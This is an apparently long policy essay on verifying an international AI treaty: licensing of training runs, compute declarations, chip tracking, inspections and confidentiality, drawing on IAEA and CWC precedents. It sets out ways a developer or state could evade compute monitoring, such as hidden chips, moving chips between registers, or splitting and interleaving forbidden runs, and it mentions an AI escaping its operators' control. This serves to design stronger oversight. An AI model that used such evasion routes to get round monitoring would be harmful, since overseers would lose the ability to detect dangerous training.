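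States also need a way to suspend recognition quickly. Regulators around the world relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, which it could not have done if it had been obliged to wait for the FAA. The European regulator carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. An AI treaty should let any party suspend recognition at once, provided it gives the others its reasons and the treaty body reviews the case within a fixed period. When a state's oversight system as a whole is insufficient, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern", which does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe. A similar notice about an AI authority could suspend recognition of all its new licences until auditors confirmed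 that it had fixed the problem.

### The case against licensing

Critics object that licensing without known criteria gives officials arbitrary power, and events in the United States in 2026 support them. The president's June order on AI disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as Just Security noted. The same month, however, the administration used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which the Center for American Progress called de facto licensing. Ball complained in Hyperdimensional that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government had still not published its review framework in October, and it was unclear which models the framework covered. A treaty could require authorities to publish their criteria, give reasons, decide by a deadline and allow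 appeals. These rules would not supply the missing science, but they would let applicants know what officials wanted and challenge a refusal.

Licensing delays cost developers revenue, and good procedure only reduces the loss. Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a one-month wait for a release licence takes up a quarter of it. Planning the release tests during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, would save some of this time. Some lost revenue is probably acceptable under a treaty meant to prevent catastrophes, but governments will find it harder to accept if rivals outside the treaty avoid it.

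Ball also argues that developers learn to make models safe by watching many people use them, so holding back releases slows safety work. This is a good reason to license releases in stages, perhaps to 10,000 users and then to a million. The argument is weaker against licences for training, because a model could be stolen, or misused inside the company, before its release.

Another objection is that a model is the wrong thing to license, because developers make many models and future ones may change every day as they learn. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI when the essay appeared, prefers to have government-licensed private auditors certify the developer. Such auditors might also be trusted more abroad than a US agency. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) questions how independent they would be. If Tarn could choose and pay its own auditor, it would have an incentive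 to choose a lenient one, so the national authority should assign the auditors and set their fees. A developer licence is better suited to models that keep changing, but a well-run company can still train a dangerous model. The treaty should therefore keep a separate licensing decision for the largest training runs, which are few and take months to plan.

Truth on the Market also objects that the debate treats AI as a single thing, although its layers call for different interventions. For example, Guha and colleagues point out that someone seeking information about biological weapons can already use a search engine or a library, so regulators might do more good by restricting the materials needed to make the weapons. Such controls are worth having with or without licensing, but they would do little against an AI system that attacks computer networks or escapes its operators' control, because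 neither requires a restricted material.

Customers and courts could mistake a licence for proof that a model is safe, which current tests cannot provide. The licence should therefore state only that the applicant met listed requirements on a given date, and national law should provide that holding a licence is no defence if the model causes harm.

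## Declaring training runs and compute, and checking the declarations

When a state declares a training run that it has licensed, other governments must decide how much to trust the declaration. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that existing rules based on training compute rely on developers' own reports, because no technical method exists for verifying training. A treaty could already improve on self-reporting, but mostly by sending inspectors to count chips and read records.

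### What to declare, when, and over whose signature

The MIRI draft has the most detailed declaration duties. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each State party must submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register must list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where they have them, and the links between them, because chips with fast connections can train one model together. The state must update the register at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, even within the country, and the treaty body has to approve the move. Broken chips count as working until the treaty body certifies their destruction, so a company cannot report working chips as scrap.

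The 120-day deadline for a complete register of clusters conflicts with the drafters' own timetable. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Owners of smaller clusters should also have reported them by day 100, but the drafters allow two years for finding unreported ones. A state could therefore meet every date in the timetable and still break the treaty by filing an incomplete register on day 120. It would be better to require a full register of clusters above 100 H100-equivalents within 120 days and of smaller ones within two years, and to make the state add any cluster it discovers within a fortnight of finding it.

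Training runs above 10^22 FLOP must be reported and have the inspectors' written approval before they begin. The treaty body also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run, and must be told of each one made. But the draft sets no minimum notice period. It requires an estimate of the FLOP but sets no deadline for the final figure. The CWC handles this better. Before each year starts, states declare the chemical production they expect, and within 90 days of its end they declare what their plants made, so that inspectors can compare the two.

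Neither of the MIRI articles on declarations specifies who signs. There should be two signatures, since the state declares facts that the company supplies. An executive at Tarn responsible for the data centre would sign the company's return to the national authority, so that the criminal law can penalise a false return. The head of the authority would sign the declaration to the treaty body and mark which facts the authority had checked and which it had only passed on.

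| | Facilities and chips | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Contents in the MIRI draft | Location, chip types and numbers, serial numbers, links | Code, data, expected FLOP |
| When due in the MIRI draft | Within 120 days, then every 90 days; 14 days before a transfer | Before the run starts |
| Worth adding | Power supply and cooling capacity, halls still empty | Sites, dates and licence number; filing 30 days ahead; actual FLOP within 14 days of the end |
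| Signed for the company by | The executive in charge of the site | The executive in charge of the run |
| Signed for the state by | The head of the national authority | The head of the national authority |

### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the declared sites. Checking completeness is much harder, as IAEA nuclear inspectors found in Iraq.

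Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounts that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. They checked only the material Iraq had declared, and correctly confirmed that it was where Iraq said it was. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. They discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb by several methods, at undeclared sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha. A defector helped them find the right places.

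The IAEA's agreements already covered all of a state's nuclear material, but in practice its inspectors had verified what states declared. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept in addition to its safeguards agreement. The state has to declare much that involves no nuclear material, such as research on enrichment, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and the use of every building on a nuclear site. The first declaration is due within 180 days, with updates every year. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. By June 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, 144 states allowed such visits. Even so, in recent years the IAEA has been able to conclude for only a little over half of the states with a protocol that all their nuclear material was in peaceful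 use.

The wider declaration helps because a government that hides one thing has to make all its other figures match. Suppose Tarn's home state declares a site with 100,000 H100s, which need about 140 megawatts with their cooling, and the site's grid contract is for 200 megawatts. The extra 60 megawatts could supply another 43,000 chips. The treaty body can ask the state to explain the difference, which it would not have seen from a list of chips alone. There may be an innocent reason, such as a hall that Tarn plans to fill next year.

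AI inspectors would have no equivalent of environmental sampling, though, which is one of the IAEA's best tools. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, so a check on whether its declaration was correct also revealed that it was incomplete. Removing a rack of chips leaves only an empty space and perhaps more cooling capacity than the remaining chips need.

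### How the CWC inspects industry

The CWC lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules and also covers ordinary chemical plants whose equipment could be used to make weapons. Inspectors give a plant with Schedule 2 chemicals (those that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses) 48 hours' notice and can stay for four days. They give Schedule 3 and ordinary plants five days' notice and normally stay for one day. They walk through the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of chemicals that should not be there. A state receives at most 20 inspections a year of its Schedule 3 and ordinary plants combined, however large its industry.

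The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections in 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel. With roughly 5,000 declared sites, that rate covers about one site in 20 each year. Selection is partly random but favours riskier plants, so their chance of inspection is higher.

Late declarations have been a lasting problem. In 2007 the OPCW's Executive Council asked states that missed the deadline to explain why, and OPCW staff have reported on late declarations since. The worst early case was the United States, whose main industry declaration was due in May 1997 but did not arrive until the spring of 2000 because its national regulations came late. Until then, inspectors could visit commercial plants in other countries but not in the United States.

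Omissions from a declaration are more serious than delays in submitting it. Under Assad, Syria declared fewer than 30 chemical weapons sites. In 2025, after his government fell, the OPCW said it had information about more than 100 other places that might have been involved. OPCW staff had repeatedly voiced doubts about the declaration for a decade but could not establish what was missing while Assad was in power.

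*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. An AI treaty inspectorate that made as many visits a year as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could visit all of them in under six years, and one five times as large could do so in about a year. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, or 100 H100s. Visiting all of those once would take between 40 and 125 years at the OPCW's pace.

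### Looking for undeclared chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of AI declarations into four questions: whether the developer produced its models in the way it claims, whether the models and data meet the rules, whether all the work at known data centres is accounted for, and whether anyone has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Only the last question is about undeclared hardware, and it is the check that Iraq would have failed.

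Supply-chain records are the best starting point for checking declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, since few companies make advanced chips and a developer can spread one training run over many sites. The treaty body would collect production figures from the manufacturers, subtract the chips that buyers declare, and investigate any that are unaccounted for.

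Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to a mixture of small known firms and unknown owners. They think investigators could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Smuggling makes the sales records less reliable where they matter most. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

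Satellites can narrow the search, because large data centres need unusual cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a 2,000-square-metre building stands out. Smaller sites are harder to identify by their cooling, since an operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

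Electricity data stop being useful at about the same size. A 10-megawatt load is conspicuous, but a 0.1-megawatt load looks like that of millions of ordinary business customers. A government helping to hide the chips could also put them in a facility that already uses a lot of power. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter for this reason.

Sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this figure rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may well do better. They cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state deliberately hides its chips. Even 10,000 is far too many for the MIRI draft, since that many H100s running at 40% of full speed would reach its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under three days.

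The search for hidden chips becomes easier with time if inspectors track every new chip from the factory to a declared site, because the hidden stock can then only shrink as old chips fail and become obsolete. The risk is greatest in the first few years, and a government that expects a treaty has a reason to hide chips before it signs. States should therefore begin exchanging sales records during the negotiations.

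### Checking what declared chips do

Inspectors at a declared site can start by counting the chips, checking their serial numbers against the register, and installing cameras and seals so that nobody can remove chips unseen. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could do this immediately if they had physical access. The IAEA already monitors nuclear facilities this way, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

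The operator logs every job, with the chips it used and the hours it took, as evidence of what the chips compute. It then tries to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The log is only the operator's claim, so inspectors need some way to test it.

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. Developers regularly save the unfinished model during training. An inspector picks two consecutive saved versions, loads the earlier one onto computers that both sides trust, trains it on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the later version. Faking a long series of versions that passes this test should be very difficult.

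Repeating part of a training run to check it also takes a lot of compute at the frontier. Tarn's large run performs 7 × 10^23 FLOP in an hour, and a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would need three weeks to repeat that hour. It would need a little over eight hours to repeat one minute. Developers would therefore have to save versions of the model, or at least partial records, far more often than they need for their own purposes.

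Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results, and a cheat could use those differences to conceal a violation. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, argues that an operator can make its work exactly repeatable by recording a few details, such as the chip type, the software versions and the number of requests processed together.

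An operator can also leave a job out of the log, and re-running samples from the log will not reveal the omission. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device on the cables connecting the chips to the outside world. It computes a short code, or hash, from all the data that passes. The hash does not reveal the data, but it will no longer match if the operator later changes the data. Inspectors keep the hashes and demand the data for a random selection of them. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the site handles.

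This encouraging result assumes that inspectors can recognise a false record when they draw one. If faulty hardware or software made honest records fail the test once in a thousand times, the same 3,200 checks would produce about three false alarms. Cankaya's working paper treats this as a serious weakness, since a cheat could blame a malfunction and a nervous government could suspect cheating when equipment had simply failed. The parties need to agree beforehand how to respond to a mismatch. For example, inspectors could check a second sample, then the full record of the job, and then make a visit.

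The device sits at the edge of the site, so it is meant to stop a developer from secretly removing the results of a hidden run, but it does not directly prevent the run. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover undeclared data centres.

Tests of such equipment are at an early stage. The hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that combines network devices with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including failures. Amodo gives no results for either project. Success on one rack would be only limited evidence that the equipment would work at a site with 100,000 chips backed by a hostile government.

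Checks on training lag behind checks on models already in use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers, describes a prototype for repeating a model's answers and says that proving which model is running looks feasible with current methods. A treaty based on training compute would need evidence of how much compute a training run used, which the report lists as a direction for future research.

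### How exact the accounts must be

Take a declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a top speed of 990 × 10^12 FLOP per second, working at 40% of that speed. Over the 90 days between two registers it performs

100,000 × (990 × 10^12 FLOP per second) × 0.4 × (7.78 million seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the operator can account for 99% of the 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the remaining 1% is 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times the MIRI ceiling. To rule out even one forbidden run, the operator would need records accounting for about 99.7% of the total.

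| Error in the account | Hidden FLOP in 90 days | Compared with the 10^24 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of chip time unexplained | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3 times |
| 325 chips missing from the register | 1 × 10^24 | Equal |
| 7 hours of the whole site missing from the log | 1 × 10^24 | Equal |
| Chips work at 41% of full speed, operator declares 40% | 7.7 × 10^24 | Nearly 8 times |

The last error is the hardest to deal with, because operators do not know their average speed to within one percentage point for every job, and an inspector with a power meter knows it less precisely. A treaty body therefore could not find a run of 10^24 FLOP by accounting for a site's total FLOP, because measurement error would hide it.

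The treaty body should count chip-hours instead. The site has 216 million of them in 90 days, a figure the treaty body can calculate almost exactly if it knows the number of chips. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40% of full speed, but a cheat would work faster. With 8-bit numbers and MIRI's optimistic assumptions, the run takes 280,000 chip-hours, or 0.13% of the total, and the treaty body has to set the margin for this case.

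Operators also need to provide evidence of idle time. Large sites lose more than 1% of their chip-hours to faults, repairs and waiting, and several forbidden runs could fit into 1% of a quarter logged as idle. The MIRI draft lets the treaty body require operators to switch off chips whose use it cannot verify, and have inspectors confirm that they stay off. A seal on the power connection would be enough for a broken server.

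Random checks can reach this level of precision if inspectors sample by chip-hour rather than by log entry, because a forbidden run could be a single entry among millions of short customer requests. With 3,200 draws by chip-hour, inspectors have about a 98% chance of hitting a run that uses 0.13% of the quarter's chip-hours. But no realistic accounting of a large site's compute would reveal a run at the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, because the site does that much work in about four minutes.

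A higher limit makes these checks easier. If a treaty required licences from 10^26 FLOP, an unlicensed run would use at least a third of the site's chip-hours for the quarter, so inspectors could tolerate an error of several per cent. But if 33 such sites each left 1% of their chip-hours unexplained, a developer could reach 10^26 FLOP by spreading one run across them, without any site looking suspicious. The treaty body should therefore add up the unexplained chip-hours for each company and each country, as well as checking each site.

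The world total will never be as exact as the accounts for a declared site. A 1% error in the count of 20.2 million chips is 202,000 chips, twice as many as the site in the example holds. Paying for accounts accurate to 0.1% at declared sites makes little sense while a million chips elsewhere have no known owner. Until sales records improve, some of that money would be better spent on people who can say where the chips went.

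### Interviews, informants and inspectors on the inside

A large training run needs engineers, technicians, electricians and suppliers, and any of them may disclose it. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence the most readily available. The other three are network devices, security features built into chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect people who develop ways to cheat to get around these technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

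It is unclear how well verification that relies on people works, because that depends on how many people know about a secret training run and how loyal they are. Under the MIRI draft, states must not punish informants or their families, contracts cannot stop informants from reporting, and other parties offer them asylum. These protections are weakest in a country where the state itself is cheating. Still, a government planning a secret run would have to trust every technician to keep quiet for months.

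AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to the buildings, internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. They could question staff and read the logs that companies already keep, so a treaty would not have to wait for new technology. The argument is persuasive for known companies. But a state and a company acting together could keep a second set of logs or do the forbidden work somewhere else, and the proposal then relies on chip sales, satellites and electricity data. The inspections would also expose nearly everything a company knows, which is a serious drawback.

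Human sources matter even more if a treaty restricts research as well as training, because a new method may need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but says some are not ready for use.

| Check | What it can establish | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
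| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable now, weak on smuggled chips |
| Satellite and power data | Sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Usable now, weaker against concealment |
| Chip counts, cameras and seals | That declared chips are present and stay there | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | Usable now, reliability unknown |
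| Inspectors inside companies | What the company's own logs and staff show | Usable now if governments grant the access |
| Network devices and power sensors | Whether activity matches the log | Small pilots |
| Re-running samples | Whether logged work is genuine | Prototypes for models in use, less advanced for training |
| Security features in chips | Location and use, without a visit | Years of development for use against a hostile state |

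### Challenge inspections

When records or informants point to an undeclared site, the MIRI draft allows the Executive Council to call for an inspection, and the state then has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, other parties may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. A State party can face at most 20 such inspections a year. Both that state and the party that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors.

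It would be hard to move a data centre in twenty-four hours, but a small cluster could be moved in that time. A thousand H100s make up about 125 servers, which a few lorries can carry away. The twenty-four hours also begin only after the Council has agreed. If the suspected site is in the United States or China, that country's government has a seat on the Council and so learns of the suspicion before monitoring begins, even if it then votes in favour.

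Under the CWC, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and the suspected state has no veto. But in the convention's first 28 years no party requested one. Accusing another government in public strains relations, the evidence usually comes from intelligence the accuser wants to protect, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the state that requested it.

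An AI treaty should therefore check that declarations are complete through short-notice visits modelled on those in the Additional Protocol, rather than rely on challenge inspections, which governments are afraid to use. IAEA staff can arrange Additional Protocol visits as part of their normal work, so no state has to accuse another. The treaty body could have a yearly quota of visits to places that merely look odd, such as a small building with a large cooling plant, and keep challenge inspections for cases where a state refuses a visit.

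### One run, one number

The licence, the declaration and the inspection report will often come from three different offices, and all three can be accurate while a forbidden run goes unnoticed. Suppose Tarn has a licence for its run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The state has declared the site and its 500,000 chips, and inspectors confirm that the chips are there and are training a model. If their report doesn't identify the model, Tarn can interrupt the licensed run for three days and train a second model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors who visited during those three days would still find the declared chips training a model.

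The national authority can remedy this at little cost by numbering every covered run and every site and requiring all later documents to use those numbers. The log then assigns each chip-hour to a run number, and the inspector checks a sample of the work against the code and data filed under that number. The three extra days would appear as chip-hours with either no run number or a false one.

| Missing link | What can go undetected |
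|---|---|
| The licence does not name the sites | Tarn trains at a site with weaker security than the authority examined |
| The site log does not give run numbers | A second run uses the same chips as a licensed one |
| Two states do not share a run number | A run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, split equally between them, stays below a threshold of 10^26 in each |
| Transfers do not refer to serial numbers on the register | Chips leave after one update and return before the next |
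| The final report does not refer to the licence | The run exceeds its permitted FLOP |

Registers filed every 90 days can miss large transfers of chips. If a state filed nothing else, Tarn could move 20,000 H100s away on day 2, use them elsewhere for the 72 days that its smaller run needs, and return them before the next register, and both registers would be correct. The 14-day notice in the MIRI draft makes the move illegal unless Tarn announces it, but inspectors will notice an unannounced move only if cameras or surprise counts cover the days between registers.

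A model also has to keep its run number after its first training. If Tarn later trains it further at another site, the new declaration should cite that number so that the authority can add the new FLOP to the earlier total.

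## Protecting trade secrets and model weights in declarations and inspections

The most informative checks on a training run also expose the most confidential information. To repeat part of Tarn's run, an inspector needs the code, the data and two saved versions of the model, which together make up nearly everything of commercial value that Tarn has. Governments and companies will resist such checks unless the treaty specifies who may see each item and where.

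### What could leak, and who would gain

| Item | Who would gain from it | Commercial loss | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rival developers, states, criminals | Very high | Very high: the thief can run and alter the model at once |
| Training code | Rival developers | High | High if it contains unpublished methods |
| Algorithmic methods | Rival developers and states | High until others find them | High: the same chips produce a stronger model |
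| Training data | Rivals, and anyone seeking personal records | Moderate to high | Usually low, but high for some biological or military data |
| Customer data | Competing sellers, spies | High, for the customers too | Depends on the customers |
| Chip locations | Thieves, saboteurs, military planners | Low | High in a crisis |

A commercial loss mostly moves money from one company to another, and a court or an insurer can in principle make it good. Nobody can undo the damage when a rival state learns how to build a stronger model. Such a leak also weakens the treaty's own limits. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about 289 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but a leaked method that gets the same result from a third of the compute would cut that to 96 days.

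Commercial and security losses call for different rules. Competitors must not see a company's customer list, but a foreign arms control official can probably read it without much harm. Chip locations are of little use to competitors, but the MIRI draft allows states to attack a data centre as a last resort, so its register of chips would also serve as a list of targets.

Weights and methods also leak in different ways. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief has to carry a disk out of the building or send the data over a network, which takes 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Guards and network monitors have a fair chance of noticing either. A method may fit in one sentence, and an inspector who has read it will still know it after leaving the site.

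### The CWC's confidentiality rules

Chemical companies had similar worries about their production processes. Governments held trial inspections in their own countries before the Chemical Weapons Convention was finalised. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) draws on these trials in comparing the draft with earlier arms control treaties. AI negotiators could hold trial inspections at a few data centres, and would learn more from them than from arguing about hypothetical leaks.

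The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets inspectors request only the minimum information they need. They may not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to compliance. Photographs and plans that matter only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there. Where possible, staff in The Hague store information in a form that does not identify the plant.

A separate policy, rather than the annex, defines the classes of information. OPCW (2017) sets out the current version. The last column below is a suggestion for AI.

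| Class | Harm from disclosure | Examples under the CWC | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some prejudice to the convention, a state or a company | General reports on verification | Totals of licensed runs |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished facts about production, inspection reports | Chip counts for each hall |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, customer lists | Logs of computing jobs, details of site security |

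A state chooses the confidentiality class for whatever it supplies. If it shows inspectors something sensitive without naming a class, they must treat the material as Highly Protected. But the state may not use secrecy to hide a violation.

A document's class determines how carefully people must handle it, but does not by itself determine who receives it. All States parties routinely get one another's declarations, even Highly Protected ones, because each has a right to be assured that the others comply. Copying this rule would be dangerous in an AI treaty that required declarations to include training code, because Tarn's code would go to every member government.

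OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the annex bars them from ever disclosing confidential information, even after their employment ends. A state gets 30 days' notice before a staff member is cleared to see confidential information about that state. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. The organisation is not liable for its staff's breaches.

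AI inspectors would also need limits on their later employment, because developers want to hire most of the people who can read training code. A two-year ban on working for any frontier developer after leaving would be sensible, though the treaty body would have to pay higher salaries to make up for it. Liability for stolen frontier weights is harder to arrange, because a theft could cost a company billions of dollars, far more than a treaty body could pay from its own budget. Any promise of compensation would therefore have to come from the member states.

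### Managed access

Managed access lets inspectors answer their question while the host hides what they do not need to see. It matters most in challenge inspections, because the host has had little time to prepare. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows only specially designated inspectors to conduct them. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, log computers off and limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random or, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to an area. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

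These techniques work well for counting the chips in a data centre. Covering the screens doesn't hinder inspectors, since they only need to see hardware. Random selection also works. A site with 100,000 H100s has about 12,500 servers, and if the operator has secretly emptied 125 of them, inspectors who randomly select and open 300 have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty server. If the operator has emptied only ten, the chance falls to 22%.

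Managed access helps much less when inspectors need to find out what the chips are computing, because the evidence is in the same files and on the same screens as the secrets.

### Known breaches and disputes

The best documented confidentiality breach at the OPCW followed an investigation into an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, and did not involve a company's secrets. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), an inspector who disagreed with his colleagues recruited university professors to study two gas cylinders, against his team leader's instructions. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but it contained Highly Protected files. A version of his assessment appeared on a website in May 2019. A second former inspector had discussed confidential details with staff who had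 no need to know them.

Outside investigators hired by the OPCW interviewed 29 people but could not establish who had sent the document to the website. Both men refused to cooperate. Russian and Syrian supporters called them whistleblowers, and the published account of their conduct comes from the OPCW, which they had criticised. The OPCW responded by introducing compulsory training and requiring a yearly statement about the rules from each staff member.

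An AI treaty could face the same kind of leak if an inspector believes that the treaty body is ignoring a violation. The MIRI draft would make such a leak harder to handle because it voids contract terms that stop people from reporting violations, and an inspector's secrecy agreement might count as such a term. The treaty should give inspectors a protected way to dissent, such as appealing to a panel cleared to see the same files, and should explicitly exclude sending code or weights to outsiders from that protection.

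Disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality go to the Confidentiality Commission. *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024) describes a mock case that the commission's members would use to practise conciliation and arbitration. There appears to be no public record of the commission settling a real case.

The OPCW has inspected industrial sites several thousand times since 1997, and no confirmed case of an inspector passing on a company's process seems to have become public. That is encouraging, but leaks could have gone unreported, since a company has little reason to publicise one and might never notice it. Some governments have added their own safeguards. The US Senate, for example, insisted that all samples from American plants be analysed in laboratories in the United States. This protects manufacturers,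 but other states have to trust tests done in the country being inspected.

### The MIRI draft as a test

The MIRI draft's rules are reasonably good at stopping an individual inspector from stealing files. The technical body's staff can see all the training data and code for a run above 10^22 FLOP, but they view the data under supervision and the site logs their access. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away.

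The technical body could expose far more secrets. Scher and colleagues let it request copies of the model during and after training, and require it to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. But another article says that parties will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The two articles therefore conflict over whether the technical body must hand over Tarn's weights. A drafter should exempt weights, code and training data from the duty to share, and state that the exemption prevails over conflicting articles.

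American and Chinese companies would be the first to object, because inspectors from the rival state would be on site. AMC Insights (2026) found that 95% of bilateral treaties use inspectors from the parties themselves, while 47.4% of multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution. The MIRI draft is meant for the whole world but uses inspectors from the parties, as most bilateral treaties do. Institutional inspectors would let fewer governments see the code, but only if the institution were allowed to withhold it from the American and Chinese governments.

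Japan or France would have a different complaint, that they would receive nothing comparable in return for their companies' secrets. Hospitals and data protection authorities would worry about foreign officials reading health records in the training data. Armed forces would want no inspectors at all. The draft offers more automated checks and less access for foreigners at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues admit that unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if others thought it unfair. Reduced access would also make these sites an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run.

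Supervised runs may use only techniques on an approved list, so if the list is public, access to their code should reveal few secret methods. Copying MIRI's access rules into a treaty that licenses frontier training would expose far more, because a run like Tarn's, at 2 × 10^27 FLOP, would use the company's newest methods.

### Fingerprints of files

A cryptographic commitment binds a developer to a file's exact contents without revealing them. It uses the same kind of hash as the proposed network devices. Before training, Tarn runs its code through a hash function such as SHA-256 and files only the resulting 64 characters. On day 60, an inspector at the site hashes the code Tarn shows and checks that the result matches the filed hash.

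Short facts need more protection than a hash alone. If Tarn filed the hash of its chip count, a rival could hash every number up to a million in about a second and see which one matched. Tarn should therefore append a long random number to the count before hashing it, and reveal the random number only at the inspection.

Hash functions are well tested and take little computing power, but they can become insecure over time. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. A cheat who could do this with the current standard could file one hash and later show whichever file looked better. The treaty should specify the hash function in a technical annex and might require hashes from two different functions.

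A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed. Tarn could submit the hash of harmless code and run something else, so inspectors still have to check that the file matches what the chips ran. A zero-knowledge proof would go further, convincing an inspector that a statement about a training run is true without revealing anything else. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that this is possible for frontier training, but no working system is available to a treaty body today.

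### Sealed computers that both sides trust

Suppose the treaty body wants to test Tarn's model with 1,000 secret questions about dangerous pathogens. It does not want Tarn to see the questions, because Tarn could train the model to answer them wrongly. Tarn does not want to hand over its weights. Both load their files into a sealed computer that runs only a program they have both approved. The program puts the questions to the model, prints one score and a hash of the weights, then erases everything. Inspectors can use the hash to check that the model Tarn later releases is the one it tested.

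Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this, called Confidential Computing. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected basic private tests to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-funded state. A government that owns the building where a chip is housed can take the chip apart, and the other side may suspect that the manufacturer built in a backdoor.

Baker and colleagues therefore also propose small trusted clusters, separate from the developer's chips, that both sides can guard. In 2025 they listed building these clusters as work still to be done, along with finding a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design. Scher and colleagues thought that year that strong security features in chips would take two to five more years, and they knew of little recent progress. The 2026 projects at Amodo and Lucid Computing involve a rack or a small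 test site. Governments can begin joint trials with this technology, but it is not developed enough for a treaty to depend on.

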